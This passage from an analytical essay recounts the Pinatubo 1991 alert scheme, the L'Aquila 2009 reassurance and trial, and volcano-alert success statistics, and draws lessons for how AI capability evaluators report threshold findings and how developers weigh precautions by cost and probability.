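Another weakness was that the scheme assumed activity would build up in stages. On 2 June Richard Hoblitt, one of the American scientists, warned colleagues that Pinatubo might erupt suddenly, with little more warning than it had already given. If it had, an official who planned to act at Level 4 might never have had the chance.

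### Waiting before lowering the level

The scheme also had stand-down rules, which set how long scientists had to wait to lower the alert after activity fell to the next lower level. The wait was one week for going from Level 4 to Level 3, and 72 hours for going from Level 3 to Level 2.

The fixed waiting period before lowering the alert level was meant to guard against a lull before an eruption. Rising magma causes earthquakes by breaking rock. Near the surface, it may have no more rock to break, or it may lose gas, stiffen and stop for a while. The earthquakes then die down even though the danger is at least as high as before. Fixing the length of the wait also helped to ensure that the level would eventually come down if the unrest was over.

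Pinatubo soon had such a lull. The scientists raised the alert to Level 4 on 7 June, during an intense swarm of earthquakes. Around 11 that night the earthquakes suddenly declined, and the volcano stayed fairly quiet for about 30 hours. Harlow and colleagues recall that some of the team felt they had overreacted, while others were confident that the activity would return.

It did return on 9 June. Even if the scientists had come to doubt their warning on the night of 7 June and decided that activity was back at Level 3, the rule would have kept the alert at Level 4 until 14 June, two days after the first large explosion.

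Gas emissions had fallen too, from more than 5,000 tonnes a day on 28 May to 260 on 5 June. The scientists suspected that the top of the magma had sealed the passages through which gas escaped, and that pressure was building underneath. They counted the fall as one reason for raising the alert to Level 3, although someone who followed only the gas might have thought the danger was passing.

### Explaining the danger

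On 17 May the scientists used a probability tree to brief the head of the national Office of Civil Defense and the commanders at Clark. The tree started with the possible causes of the unrest and branched into the possible outcomes. The scientists gave each branch a probability and multiplied the probabilities along each path to get the chance of the outcome at its end. To use invented figures, if the magma had a 50% chance of erupting, an eruption had a 40% chance of being large, and a large eruption had a 15% chance of reaching the base, the overall chance would be 3%.

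The team's actual estimate for the base was also about 3%. It was for pyroclastic flows, which are fast, deadly avalanches of hot gas and rock. The scientists warned that the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Punongbayan and colleagues thought the tree showed clearly where the uncertainties were, but that it was too technical for most people and made subjective guesses look more precise than they were. They never learned whether officials used the tree in their decisions.

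They also needed to know how large an eruption might be, so the geologists mapped the deposits of earlier eruptions and dated the charcoal in them. The results suggested that Pinatubo erupted every 500 to 1,000 years, and that all the earlier eruptions they could identify had been large. They could therefore tell officials in May that they did not know whether or when Pinatubo would erupt, but an eruption would almost certainly be big.

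This was useful to say while the chance of an eruption was still uncertain. Similarly, an AI evaluator could have good evidence of how much harm a capability would do before having good evidence of when a model will acquire it.

The hazard map, which the team began distributing on 23 May, covered the combined reach of all the past eruptions they had found, plus a buffer of one to two kilometres. Clark was at the edge of the danger zone. A rough sketch of the map showed that ash could fall anywhere, but a neater version confined it to the areas that were usually downwind. When the wind later changed, people outside those areas concluded that the map was wrong.

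For evacuations, PHIVOLCS used circles around the summit instead of the zones on the map. The circles included some safe ground, and evacuating people from there left less transport for those who needed it more. But officials could draw the circles with a pencil on a string and widen them easily.

Many officials had never heard of a pyroclastic flow. The scientists showed them a video that the French volcanologist Maurice Krafft had made after officials in Colombia did not understand the warnings of a 1985 eruption. Audiences ranged from villagers to President Corazon Aquino. People first reacted with shock or disbelief, but the video gradually persuaded some of the sceptics. The team worried about exaggerating the danger and did not try to get the video shown on television as the eruption approached, which they later regretted.

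### The alerts and evacuations in June

Seismic activity began to increase on 1 June, and within two weeks PHIVOLCS had gone from Level 2 to the top of the scale.

| Date | Level | What prompted the change | Evacuation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | 2 | Persistent earthquakes, rumbling and the risk of more steam explosions | 10 km |
| 5 June | 3 | More earthquakes and ash, a sudden fall in gas and a false report of new lava | 10 km |
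| 7 June | 4 | An intense earthquake swarm | 20 km on the west side |
| 9 June | 5 | A cloud of ash that observers mistook for a pyroclastic flow | 20 km on all sides |
| 14 June | 5 | Increasingly violent activity after the first large explosions | 30 km |
| 15 June | 5 | The main eruption | 40 km |

Wolfe and Hoblitt date the 30-kilometre zone to 12 June instead. About 10,000 Aeta moved to camps after the Level 3 alert, some of them for the second time, and by 9 June or soon after, about 25,000 people had evacuated. On 10 June the Air Force moved 14,500 people out of Clark. The mayor of a nearby city accused the Americans of overreacting and causing panic.

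Punongbayan and colleagues report that the moves to Level 3 and Level 4 forced civil and military leaders to speed up their plans sharply, and that Clark moved its hospital patients early because they needed more time. The observers' mistaken move to Level 5 on 9 June also helped, because it persuaded more people to leave before the large eruptions began. If the volcano had then gone quiet, the error could have discredited the whole scheme.

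Cornelius and Voight, two scientists in the United States, tried to calculate when Pinatubo would erupt. *Real-time Seismic Amplitude Measurement (RSAM) and Seismic Spectral Amplitude Measurement (SSAM) Analyses* describes how they received earthquake data up to 10 June by fax and applied the failure forecast method, which gave a date of about 12 June. They sent the result when their fax office opened the next morning, but the eruption had already begun.

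They later tried the method on earlier data. With measurements up to the morning of 7 June, it would have given a forecast window of 12 to 20 June. This could have supported the Level 4 alert, which PHIVOLCS issued on 7 June anyway. In May there was no trend to extend, so the method could not have justified starting preparations a month earlier.

Lulls affected the calculation as well. When Cornelius and Voight analysed data up to the evening of 13 June, the exponent α was 1.70, which gives an eruption date. With seven more hours of data, after activity had slowed, α was 0.20, which gives no date without a separate threshold. With another seven hours, it was 1.63. A forecaster who relied on the middle result could have withdrawn a good forecast the day before the main eruption.

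### Who received the warning

The main eruption lasted about nine hours. Pyroclastic flows travelled 12 to 16 kilometres and covered almost exactly the area marked on the hazard map. Punongbayan and colleagues estimate that more than 20,000 of the people who fled would certainly have died had they stayed.

Accounts from the 1990s put the death toll at 200 to 300. Most of the victims, about 180, died when roofs collapsed under ash that a passing typhoon had soaked with rain. The scientists had concentrated on the worst danger. They had put ash on their map, but had treated it more as a nuisance than as a deadly hazard.

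Within a month, PHIVOLCS staff and volunteers interviewed 234 people from the danger zones. Tayag and colleagues report that 71% had known before the Level 5 alert on 9 June that an eruption was coming. By 12 June the figure was 82%, but some of them had only noticed the signs for themselves. About a quarter of those interviewed had received no warning, official or second-hand, before the first large explosion.

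Of the 71% who knew early, about four in five responded appropriately, by leaving or preparing to leave, depending on where they lived. Others delayed because they did not expect the eruption to reach them, had crops to harvest or animals to look after, or trusted their god, Apo Namalyari, to protect them. All but five of the 234 eventually left, some only during the eruptions.

The survey could include only survivors, so it makes the response look better than it was. The bias is probably small, because very few of the people at risk died.

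The response was best in communities that belonged to LAKAS, the Aeta organisation that had first reported the unrest. Everyone there received the warning, and all but one old man left promptly. They had seen the Krafft video and heard PHIVOLCS explain the danger. These communities also had their own organisation to pass on messages, and the survey can't separate its effect from the video's.

### How people misread the levels

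The scientists had chosen the phrase "possible within 2 weeks" to avoid making a prediction. The press and the public first took it to mean that Pinatubo would erupt in exactly two weeks. After the scientists explained, many took it to mean that an eruption would certainly come within two weeks. Both readings left out the condition that the unrest had to keep increasing.

Level 4, which meant that an eruption was possible within 24 hours, caused similar trouble. When 24 hours passed without an explosion, journalists complained that the prediction had been wrong. One military commander thought he had 24 hours to evacuate Clark, although the scientists meant that an eruption could come at any moment. Punongbayan and colleagues think the Filipino phrase for "might occur" would have been clearer than the English word "possible".

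Level 5 had a different fault. The scientists meant it for large explosive eruptions, but its definition left out the words "large explosive". When a small lava dome began to form on 7 June, an eruption was technically in progress, although the dangerous one had not begun.

This caused more serious problems in 1992. Another dome began to grow that July, and PHIVOLCS raised the alert straight from Level 3 to Level 5 and kept it there for months, though residents could see no eruption. PHIVOLCS recommended evacuation only within 10 kilometres, but one local council remembered the wider zone of 1991 and ordered people out of villages farther away. A radio announcer told listeners that Pinatubo would erupt within 72 hours and wrongly named PHIVOLCS as the source. In a second survey, 8% of 130 people living outside the official zone said they had received an evacuation order. Punongbayan and colleagues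 think the long Level 5 alert probably reduced the trust they had earned the year before.

PHIVOLCS revised the scheme in December 1992. It reserved Level 5 for large explosive eruptions and put small ones under Level 4. It also changed the eruption forecasts from "within 2 weeks" to "within days to weeks" and from "within 24 hours" to "within hours to days". The waiting periods for leaving Levels 3 and 4 both became two weeks.

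The looser periods are harder to mistake for a deadline, but they are less useful to someone deciding whether to start preparations that take ten days. The revision also removed the trend condition from Level 3, changing the requirement from "relatively high and increasing" unrest to "relatively high" unrest. That may suit a volcano that has already erupted and whose unrest continues for years. An AI evaluator has more reason to keep the condition, because any estimate of the time left depends on how fast capabilities are improving.

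Punongbayan and colleagues later wished they had worried less about overstating the danger and more about speeding up the evacuation plans. They also wished they had given stronger warnings about wet ash and left a wider margin around the danger zone. They recommended that officials who had lived through earlier eruptions talk to those facing a new one, since a mayor is more likely to listen to another mayor than to a scientist. But they drew these lessons after a huge eruption proved them right. If Pinatubo had gone quiet in June, they might well have regretted warning too strongly.

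### How much was luck

In *Volcanic Risk Mitigation that Could Have Been Derailed but Wasn't* (2021), Christopher Newhall, one of the American scientists, lists ways the effort could have failed. He puts the number of deaths at about 400, which is higher than in the earlier accounts.

Luck partly determined who noticed the danger and who was free to respond. Pinatubo had no instruments in early April, so the alert depended on the Aeta and the nuns going promptly to PHIVOLCS. Taal, a volcano closer to Manila, was restless at the same time, and if it had erupted, PHIVOLCS would have had little attention to spare for Pinatubo. The US government's aid agency at first opposed sending the American team, and agreed only after two weeks and the ambassador's intervention.

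The warning also succeeded partly because Pinatubo did erupt. Newhall thinks the magma could have stalled at any time until the end of May. Magma rose again in July 1992, and according to *FIRE and MUD*, a collection of scientific papers on the eruption, the process resembled that of 1991 but did not set off a large explosion. If the same had happened in 1991, the unrest would have ended without an eruption, and Newhall believes that Raymundo Punongbayan, the director of PHIVOLCS, could have lost his job.

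Everyone could see the smaller explosions of 12 June in the clear weather, and they convinced most of the remaining sceptics. If Pinatubo had gone straight to its main eruption, more Aeta would have died, because people were still leaving on the morning of 15 June. The main eruption was also about the size the scientists had planned for. They later learned that some earlier eruptions had been several times larger, and one that size might have killed several hundred thousand people.

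Other parts of the success depended more on judgement. The scientists could have dismissed the earthquakes as fault activity or taken the fall in gas as a sign of safety, as experts had done at other volcanoes. Punongbayan could have waited for better evidence. Newhall recalls that some of the team thought the Level 5 alert was premature, but it gave people several more days to leave.

Whether the warnings were justified depended less on luck. At the end of May, the team saw about an even chance of an eruption that could kill tens of thousands of people. That was reason enough to prepare, and would still have been if the magma had stalled. The eruption made the scientists' judgement look better, but it did not change the evidence they had at the time.

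Harlow and colleagues write, however, that only about a week separated their first confident warning from the first explosion. The map, the briefings and most of the showings of the video came before that warning, while the alert was still at Level 2 and the earthquakes showed no upward trend. If the team had waited for Level 3 to start this work, they would have had seven days to do what took most of May.

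## L'Aquila 2009: how reassurance took the place of a warning

L'Aquila is a city in the Apennine mountains of central Italy. An earthquake in 1703 killed about 6,000 people in and around it, and the 2004 national hazard map placed the area among the most dangerous in the country. In October 2008, a swarm of small earthquakes, with no clear main one, began nearby. At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April 2009, a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people and forced more than 65,000 from their homes.

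The swarm of small earthquakes around L'Aquila had made a large one more likely, although nobody could have used the swarm to predict the earthquake that followed. Six days before that earthquake, a senior official told residents on television that there was no danger.

### The swarm and the unofficial predictions

More than 100 tremors shook the area in March 2009. In *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk*, Imperiale and Vanclay (2019) drew on more than 1,100 pages of court documents. They report that buildings were cracking, schools often closed as a precaution, and some residents asked for inspections and emergency plans. The people they interviewed said the city had no emergency plans.

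Giampaolo Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, added to the alarm. He measured radon, a gas that can escape when rock cracks, and believed it could reveal a coming earthquake. At the end of March he told the authorities that a strong one was possible within a week. *Communicating earthquake risk to the public* (Alexander, 2014) notes that Giuliani expected it near Sulmona, about 70 kilometres from L'Aquila. Anyone who had fled from Sulmona to L'Aquila would have moved towards the danger.

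On the morning of 30 March, the regional civil protection office tried to calm people by announcing in a press release that it foresaw no more shocks. A magnitude 4.1 shock, the largest so far, came that afternoon.

Guido Bertolaso, the head of Italy's Department of Civil Protection, then phoned Daniela Stati, the regional councillor responsible for civil protection. He told her that her staff must never say that no more earthquakes would come. He said he would send the country's best experts to L'Aquila the next day, that this would be "more of a media move", and that the aim was to "reassure and calm people". The experts, he told her, would say that a hundred shocks of magnitude 4 were better than silence, because they released energy and so the big one would never come.

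Bertolaso was right about the press release, but his own argument was just as wrong. A hundred shocks of magnitude 4 release about as much energy as one of magnitude 5.3, and a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about 32 times that much. Earthquakes also tend to trigger others, so a burst of small ones is a reason to expect more.

### Who said what on 31 March

The experts met for an hour as the Major Risks Commission, which advises the Italian government on disasters. The timing of the public statements shows which of them could have come from the experts.

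| When | Who | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier on 31 March | Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, in a television interview | The swarm was normal and posed no danger; scientists had confirmed that the situation was favourable, because energy was discharging |
| 6.30 to 7.30 p.m. | The experts, in the meeting | Nobody can predict earthquakes; the shocks were unlikely to grow stronger; a big earthquake would come sooner or later |
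| End of the meeting | Stati | The experts' statements would allow her to reassure the public |
| Press conference afterwards | De Bernardinis and the mayor | People should stay calm; the scientists thought no major earthquake was on the way |

In the interview, De Bernardinis also agreed that people should relax with a glass of local wine. Alexander's account implies that he said this after the meeting, but the evidence that he said it beforehand is much stronger. Imperiale and Vanclay, who follow the appeal court's judgment, place it earlier in the day. Nature reported that he recorded the interview shortly before the meeting, and according to Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site, a prosecutor told the Supreme Court the same.

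De Bernardinis had therefore told viewers what "the scientific community" thought before the experts had met. His claim about energy matches what Bertolaso had said on the phone the day before, which may be where he got it.

Viewers had no easy way to know this. Broadcasters used the interview instead of the press conference. *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication* found that at least two television stations and a newspaper presented the interview the next morning as the experts' message.

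The experts' discussion was only slightly more careful. Franco Barberi, a volcanologist who chaired the meeting, said that the swarm predicted nothing but was a reminder that L'Aquila lay in an earthquake zone, where the only defence was stronger buildings. The meeting's main conclusion, as Jordan's international commission later quoted it, was that there was no reason to call a series of small shocks "a sure precursor" of a strong one. The minutes that Alexander quotes leave out "sure". The statement is plainly true with that word, but without it a reader could easily conclude that the swarm had no bearing on the danger.

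That is close to what the public heard. Nature reports that at the press conference officials said minor shocks did not raise the risk of a major earthquake. De Bernardinis had already gone further and said that the swarm made one less likely. The experts had said that the swarm was not a reliable sign of a large earthquake, which was the only defensible claim of the three.

### Unlikely, but much likelier than before

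After the disaster, the Italian government asked an international commission of earthquake scientists what anyone could have known beforehand. The commission's report, *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (Jordan, Chen and colleagues, 2011), distinguishes predictions from forecasts. A prediction is a claim that an earthquake will or will not happen in a given place and period, while a forecast is the probability that one will. The commission found no reliable way to make short-term predictions of large earthquakes, but it found that short-term forecasts were possible because earthquakes cluster.

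They describe the effect of a swarm with a number called the probability gain:

gain = probability now ÷ long-term probability

If a destructive earthquake strikes a town once in 1,000 years on average, the chance on an ordinary day is about 1 in 365,000. A swarm of small earthquakes that raises the chance a hundredfold brings it to about 1 in 3,650, or 0.03%. Both figures describe the same day, but a resident might flee if told only that the danger is a hundred times higher, and ignore it if told only that the chance is 0.03%.

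The real figures for L'Aquila were similar. Jordan and colleagues report calculations, all made afterwards, from two kinds of statistical model:

| Model and area | Rise in the chance of a large earthquake | Chance of a large earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering model, about 3,600 square kilometres | 5 to 25 times the long-term rate | Not given |
| Clustering model, about 100 square kilometres around the swarm | About 100 times the long-term rate | Much less than 1% in a day |
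| Model from past foreshocks | About 8 to 10 times the clustering model's estimate | About 0.8% in three days |

With a 0.8% chance, a large earthquake would follow within three days in about one of 125 such situations. In the other 124, the officials who had told everyone to relax would have seemed right. The gap between the two models also shows how rough these figures are.

A forecast would have needed regular updates to be useful. If scientists had issued the three-day figure after the shock of 30 March, it would have expired on 2 April, more than three days before the earthquake. A quiet period would not have meant safety, because only six of the 26 major Italian earthquakes in the previous 60 years had a moderate shock nearby in the three days before.

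The experts did not have these figures on 31 March, and Italy had no official procedure for making short-term forecasts. But they could have said that the danger was higher than usual without giving an exact number. EARTH Magazine's *Judged unfairly in L'Aquila*, which defends them, says they would have known of published estimates that a larger, damaging shock follows a swarm in 2 to 5% of cases. It adds that at such odds most people would bet on nothing major happening. That would be a sensible bet, but residents had to decide whether to sleep in a building that might collapse, and for some of them a night in the car was a small inconvenience.

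### How California handled a similar swarm

A week before the meeting in L'Aquila, California also had a swarm of more than 50 small earthquakes, near the southern end of the San Andreas fault. The largest, on 24 March, had a magnitude of 4.8. That part of the fault had not ruptured since about 1680. The long-term chance of an earthquake of magnitude 7 or more there was about 1 in 33,000 a day.

The state's expert council met by phone three and a half hours later. It advised the emergency agency that the chance of a major earthquake over the next several days might have risen to between 1 and 5%, and that it would fall quickly during that time. The usual chance is roughly 100 to 500 times lower. The council had said that a larger earthquake probably would not follow, and none did, so its advice was not wrong.

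Jordan and colleagues, whose chair headed an earthquake research centre in California, openly acknowledge the system's faults. The advice took another day to reach the agency's local offices, and the state issued no formal public advisory, though it had issued one for a weaker shock in the same area in 2001.

The clearest mistake at L'Aquila was the reassurance rather than the lack of an alarm, since saying nothing would not have been unusual under California's rules. California used four alert levels for major earthquakes, and the council did not normally post a formal alert at the lowest, which covered a chance of 0.1 to 1% over three days. L'Aquila's 0.8% would have fallen into that band, although the comparison is rough because California's levels are for larger earthquakes.

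### What the commission recommended

Officials at L'Aquila were responding to a real problem, because Giuliani's predictions had no sound basis and were frightening people. Jordan and colleagues argue that such predictions spread when official information is missing. They recommended that Italy's civil protection department publish earthquake probabilities continuously, even in quiet periods, so people would get used to seeing them rise and fall. A resident who had followed these figures for years could have seen that the probability before the earthquake was small but unusually high.

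They also recommended an independent panel of experts that would meet regularly and report directly to the head of the department. Scientists would estimate the probabilities and keep testing their models against later earthquakes. Officials would decide what to do, using thresholds they had set in advance. At L'Aquila, by contrast, the official who called the meeting had decided what the public should hear before the experts discussed anything.

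The commission thought strict building codes did far more good than forecasts, and it did not claim that forecasts would have saved many lives. Nobody had yet worked out systematically what people should do when a danger is a hundred times higher than usual but still below 1%. The commission also warned that the public and reporters easily misread probabilities. Bertolaso had appointed the commission and asked it about the science of forecasting, not about his department's conduct.

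Italy followed some of this advice. KQED later reported that Italian scientists were testing a system to produce routine forecasts for the whole country. Alexander writes that during another swarm, in southern Italy in 2012, the department and the Major Risks Commission gave the public exemplary information.

### The trial

Two more shocks alarmed the city on the night of 5 April, a few hours before the main earthquake. Alexander examined the case of one family who went outside after the shock that came after midnight. The daughter slept in the car and survived. Her parents followed the advice of civil protection staff, went back to bed and died when the building collapsed.

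Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six of the experts with manslaughter. According to Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake*, the prosecutors argued that at least 29 people had stayed indoors that night because the commission's message had reassured them. An anthropologist who studied the witnesses' statements found that people remembered some phrases, such as the "discharge of energy".

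In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. He called their risk assessment "too approximate, generic and ineffective". He held that the experts knew the meeting had a public purpose and so should have considered the state of the buildings and corrected anything misleading that the department told the public. Physics World reports that he also blamed them for taking part uncritically in Bertolaso's "media operation".

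In November 2014 an appeal court cleared the six experts. It found that their analysis was scientifically correct, that they had only advised the department, and that the department alone was responsible for what it told the public. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but cut his sentence to two years. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014) reports that the court acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not the other 13. In November 2015 Italy's Supreme Court confirmed the outcome for all seven.

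### Did the courts punish a failure to predict?

Alexander points out that the prosecution ruled out, at the start of the trial, a case based on failure to alert people to an impending earthquake. Physics Today (2011) also reported during the trial that prosecutors did not claim the experts should have foreseen the earthquake. Many scientists abroad misunderstood this. About 5,000 American scientists signed a petition against the charges, and the letter presenting it to Italy's president said the case appeared to rest on such a failure.

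But these scientists had reason to worry about the first verdict. Cocco, Cultrera and colleagues argue in *The L'Aquila trial* (2015) that the judge misused scientific results by suggesting they could have been used to predict a large earthquake. Hindsight mattered too. If the swarm had faded, as most do, the same meeting and interview would probably have led to no trial.

The other reading is that the courts punished bad communication. This fits the charges better, as well as the final result, since the only person whose conviction survived was the one who had told the public there was no danger. Cocco and colleagues also stress that the reassurance did not come from the experts' meeting. The weak point is causation. Alexander, who thinks the trial had a solid basis, concedes that it is hard to prove that a public statement led to a particular death.

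The final ruling settled criminal guilt, but not whether the experts had done their job well. Stati told them that she would use their statements to reassure the public, and the meeting ended there. Christian Del Pinto, a seismologist who attended, testified that he had doubted their claim that a sudden increase in the strength of the shocks was unlikely, because one had happened the day before. Imperiale and Vanclay think some of the experts were complicit or naive. They also criticize the experts for focusing on the geological fault and not on the fragile buildings above it, whose condition had been known for at least 20 years.

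The trial may also have made honest warnings harder to give. An Italian geologist told Scienza in rete that many seismologists had since changed how they communicate their findings, partly out of fear and partly because they were unsure who was responsible for what.

### When "below the threshold" sounds like "nothing has changed"

The experts at L'Aquila said that nobody could predict an earthquake, but residents also wanted to know whether they were in more danger than before. An AI evaluator who reports that no model has crossed a capability threshold may likewise be correct and still leave out what people most need to know.

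Suppose an evaluator finds that the best model is at an eighth of the threshold and that capabilities are doubling every seven months. At that pace, models will reach the threshold in 21 months. At the next assessment, the best model is at a quarter of the threshold and the doubling time has fallen to 3.6 months, which leaves about seven months. The verdict is "not crossed" both times, although the time left has shrunk by two-thirds. Someone who reads only the verdicts could take them as reassurance, as residents near Pinatubo took the scientists' letter of 1990.

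Other people will also restate the verdict. A company might turn "this model has not crossed the threshold" into "this model adds no risk", and a news report might turn that into "AI is getting safer". The experts at L'Aquila let officials speak for them, and most residents never learned what the experts had said. An evaluator can reduce the risk of misleading people by quickly correcting inaccurate versions. Billi thought the experts had a legal duty to make such corrections. The higher courts disagreed, but an evaluator who wants people to understand the finding still has good reason to make them.

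The temptation to reassure is probably strongest when someone else has made an exaggerated forecast. If a well-known commentator says that AI will escape human control by March, an evaluator can truthfully reply that there is no evidence for that date. Officials at L'Aquila were equally justified in rejecting Giuliani's prediction, but they then went on to deny the danger.

Reassurance is even harder to justify for AI than it was at L'Aquila. The extra danger from an earthquake swarm usually fades within days or weeks, and a large earthquake remains unlikely throughout. AI capabilities have kept rising, so if the trend continues, a model will eventually cross any fixed threshold. Evaluators lack the long record of past events that seismologists have, so they can't calculate that a warning sign has made a dangerous model, say, 25 times more likely. They can still report how far the best model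 is from the threshold and how quickly that distance is shrinking.

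## When to raise the alert: missed eruptions, false alarms and costs

People remember the warning at Pinatubo and the reassurance at L'Aquila because of the eruption and the earthquake that followed. Neither case shows how often observatories raise an alert in time, or how often they raise one and nothing happens. Estimating those rates requires counting the forgotten cases too.

Winson and colleagues (2014) studied 194 eruptions that began between 1990 and 2013 at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries. They compared the start of each eruption with the observatory's alert levels from 30 days beforehand until the eruption ended. They also counted the alerts that were not followed by an eruption.

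| Category | What happened to the alert level | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | It did not change before or during the eruption | 75 | 39% of eruptions |
| Too late | It rose only after the eruption had begun | 76 | 39% of eruptions |
| Premature | It rose, but came down again before the eruption | 5 | 3% of eruptions |
| Almost | It rose before the eruption, but not to a high level | 28 | 14% of eruptions |
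| Timely | It rose in steps and was suitably high when the eruption began | 10 | 5% of eruptions |
| Unrest without eruption | It rose and later fell, with no eruption in the next 30 days | About 59 | 33% of alerts |

Winson and colleagues count "almost" and "timely" as successes, which gives a success rate of 19%. In more than three-quarters of cases, the observatory had not raised the alert level before the eruption began.

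Most of the eruptions were small, and small ones are hard to anticipate. A steam explosion may give no detectable sign. For larger eruptions, the success rate was about 30%. Observatories also did better at volcanoes whose vents had closed between eruptions (29%) than at those with open vents (15%), probably because rising magma has to break rock to escape a closed vent. Better instruments helped too. The success rate was 14% at volcanoes with only one or two seismometers nearby, and 43% at those with three or four and better equipment for measuring ground movement.

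Winson and colleagues suspect that some observatories also held back for fear of alarming people or driving away tourists. They advise raising alerts more freely, noting that only five alerts were premature while 151 were missing or late. That comparison overstates their case because "premature" covers only alerts that were lowered before an eruption, and alerts with no eruption are counted separately. If those count as errors too, the comparison is about 64 to 151, which still favours raising alerts sooner.

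### Whether an alert without an eruption was a mistake

The study also gives a much higher success rate, 55%, which counts every case of unrest without eruption as a correct alert. Part of the rise from 19% comes from measuring success as a share of alerts instead of eruptions, which leaves out the 75 eruptions with no alert. If they were included, the success rate would be about 38%.

There is a good argument for counting these alerts as correct. Most alert levels describe the state of the volcano, and Winson and colleagues found from reports on these episodes that the alerts matched what the volcano had been doing. But if an alert can't be wrong when no eruption follows, an observatory could improve its score by raising the level at every small tremor. Nobody can check for too few alerts either, because there is no record of how many episodes of unrest ended without an alert or an eruption.

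*Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness*, by Cameron, Prejean and colleagues (2018), handles this better by judging each alert according to what it meant. The observatory's yellow level means a volcano is restless, so a yellow alert with no eruption was not a failed forecast. Red means an eruption is under way or, in the early years, that one was expected, so it was a false alarm if nothing erupted.

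Cameron and colleagues found 23 cases of unrest without eruption and one false alarm in Alaska between 1989 and 2017. The false alarm was at Mount Spurr in the autumn of 1992, when the observatory twice announced that a large eruption was likely within 24 to 48 hours. The mistake was understandable because Spurr had erupted explosively only weeks earlier.

If AI evaluators report the current pace of progress and also forecast when a model will cross a threshold, they should keep separate records of the measurements and the forecasts. Otherwise, a run of failed forecasts will discredit the measurements.

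The observatory forecast only nine of Alaska's 53 eruptions. It forecast seven of the 21 at volcanoes with a working seismometer network and two of the 32 at volcanoes without one. It did best where the stakes were highest, forecasting all four large eruptions at monitored volcanoes that had been quiet for more than 15 years. Alerts came between half a day and 130 days before the eruption, so even a correct alert may leave too little time for a slow measure.

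Some alerts skipped the lower levels. The alert for Okmok, a volcano with a full seismic network, went straight from green to red in 2008 because the volcano was already erupting. An alert that late is still useful for aircraft, since a pilot can change course in minutes. During the 2016–2017 eruption of Bogoslof, an island volcano in Alaska, the observatory phoned its partners an average of 15 minutes after each large ash cloud began and issued a written notice after 30, according to *Short-term forecasting and detection of explosions during the 2016–2017 eruption of Bogoslof*.

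At monitored volcanoes, the observatory raised the alert level from green to yellow 31 times. In eight of those cases, an eruption had already begun. Six of the other 23 alerts, about one in four, were followed by an eruption. Whether that rate is high enough to act on depends on what the action costs.

### The cost of preparing and the loss it avoids

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, which volcanologists have adopted for evacuations. Suppose a protective measure costs C, whether or not the danger arrives. If the danger does arrive, the measure avoids a loss of L. If p is the probability of the danger, the measure avoids an average loss of p × L. It is worth taking when that is more than its cost, which means when

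p > C ÷ L

L is only the loss that the measure would prevent. If people would lose their houses whether or not they evacuated, L doesn't include the houses.

In an invented example, a developer can prepare in two ways for a model that could do serious harm. It can design stronger security and order the equipment for $2 million, which would avoid $200 million of harm if such a model arrived. It can also pause its most advanced training for several months, which would cost $150 million and avoid a further $500 million of harm. The security work is worth paying for once the chance of such a model passes 1%, but the pause is worthwhile only above 30%.

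If the developer uses a single alarm to start both measures, they cost $152 million together and avoid $700 million in losses, so the alarm should go off at a probability of about 22%. The next table gives the average gain at different probabilities, calculated as p × L minus C.

| Chance of the danger | Security work alone | Pause alone | One alarm for both | A separate level for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
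| 5% | +$8 million | −$125 million | $0 (no alarm) | +$8 million |
| 25% | +$48 million | −$25 million | +$23 million | +$48 million |
| 40% | +$78 million | +$50 million | +$128 million | +$128 million |

A single alarm does not go off at 5%, so the developer misses a cheap and worthwhile precaution, and it does go off at 25%, so the developer pauses too early. Two alert levels avoid both mistakes. A single alarm will also delay the security work while people argue about whether things are bad enough for a pause.

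The rule is most useful when the probability estimate is rough. If the evaluator estimates 10%, but the true figure could be three times higher or lower, the security work is worth doing anywhere in that range, so it can start without a better estimate. The pause is justified only at the very top of the range, 30%, so better evidence could change that decision.

However, the rule assumes that developers must act now or never, when they can usually wait and look again. Waiting does little harm only if the preparation time is short compared with the time left. The rule also needs a figure for the loss, L, and people disagree about how to put a price on deaths. If L is the end of civilisation, the rule seems to justify almost any cost at almost any probability, so it no longer helps anyone choose between measures.

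Observatories seem to consider the stakes even without doing the calculation. In one heavily populated country in the study by Winson and colleagues, the success rate was 45% at volcanoes with more than a million people nearby and about 21% at the others. This is only weak evidence, because the pattern didn't hold worldwide.

### What false alarms cost

In July 1976, La Soufrière, a volcano on the French Caribbean island of Guadeloupe, began a series of steam explosions. People in the region knew that Montagne Pelée, on nearby Martinique, had destroyed the town of Saint-Pierre and killed about 28,000 people in 1902.

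The scientists quarrelled in public about whether magma was rising. Some thought they had found fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant that magma was on its way up. Haroun Tazieff, a well-known volcanologist, insisted that the explosions were only steam and that the town below was safe. In mid-August the authorities evacuated more than 70,000 people, and most stayed away for over three months. In November an international panel judged a dangerous eruption unlikely, and people began to go home. The magma never erupted, and later analysis showed that the glass was not fresh.

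Tazieff was right about the outcome, but that doesn't make the evacuation a mistake. If there was, say, a 10% chance of another Saint-Pierre, leaving for a few weeks was surely reasonable. The length of the evacuation is harder to defend. Each extra week added to the cost, and the authorities had not agreed on what evidence would justify ending it. They also had few options between doing nothing and moving everyone.

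Long Valley is a large volcanic basin in eastern California, next to the ski resort of Mammoth Lakes. Four earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck the area in May 1980, and surveyors then found that the middle of the basin had risen about 25 centimetres. In May 1982 the US Geological Survey issued a notice of potential volcanic hazard, the lowest of its three levels at the time. The Los Angeles Times published the news first, so many local officials learned about it there.

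The notice didn't ask anyone to leave, but visitors stayed away, house prices fell and businesses blamed the scientists, although a recession was also hurting the town. No eruption followed. The county built a second road out of Mammoth Lakes and called it the Mammoth Scenic Loop. Voters threw out county supervisors who had supported the road.

The road was probably a good purchase under the cost and loss rule, because it cost little compared with the loss of a town whose only exit was blocked, and it remained useful after the unrest had eased. But Long Valley also shows that people's reactions to a warning can do harm. An evaluator who announces that a developer's models are improving unusually fast might frighten its customers or investors, even if the evaluator asks only for extra testing.

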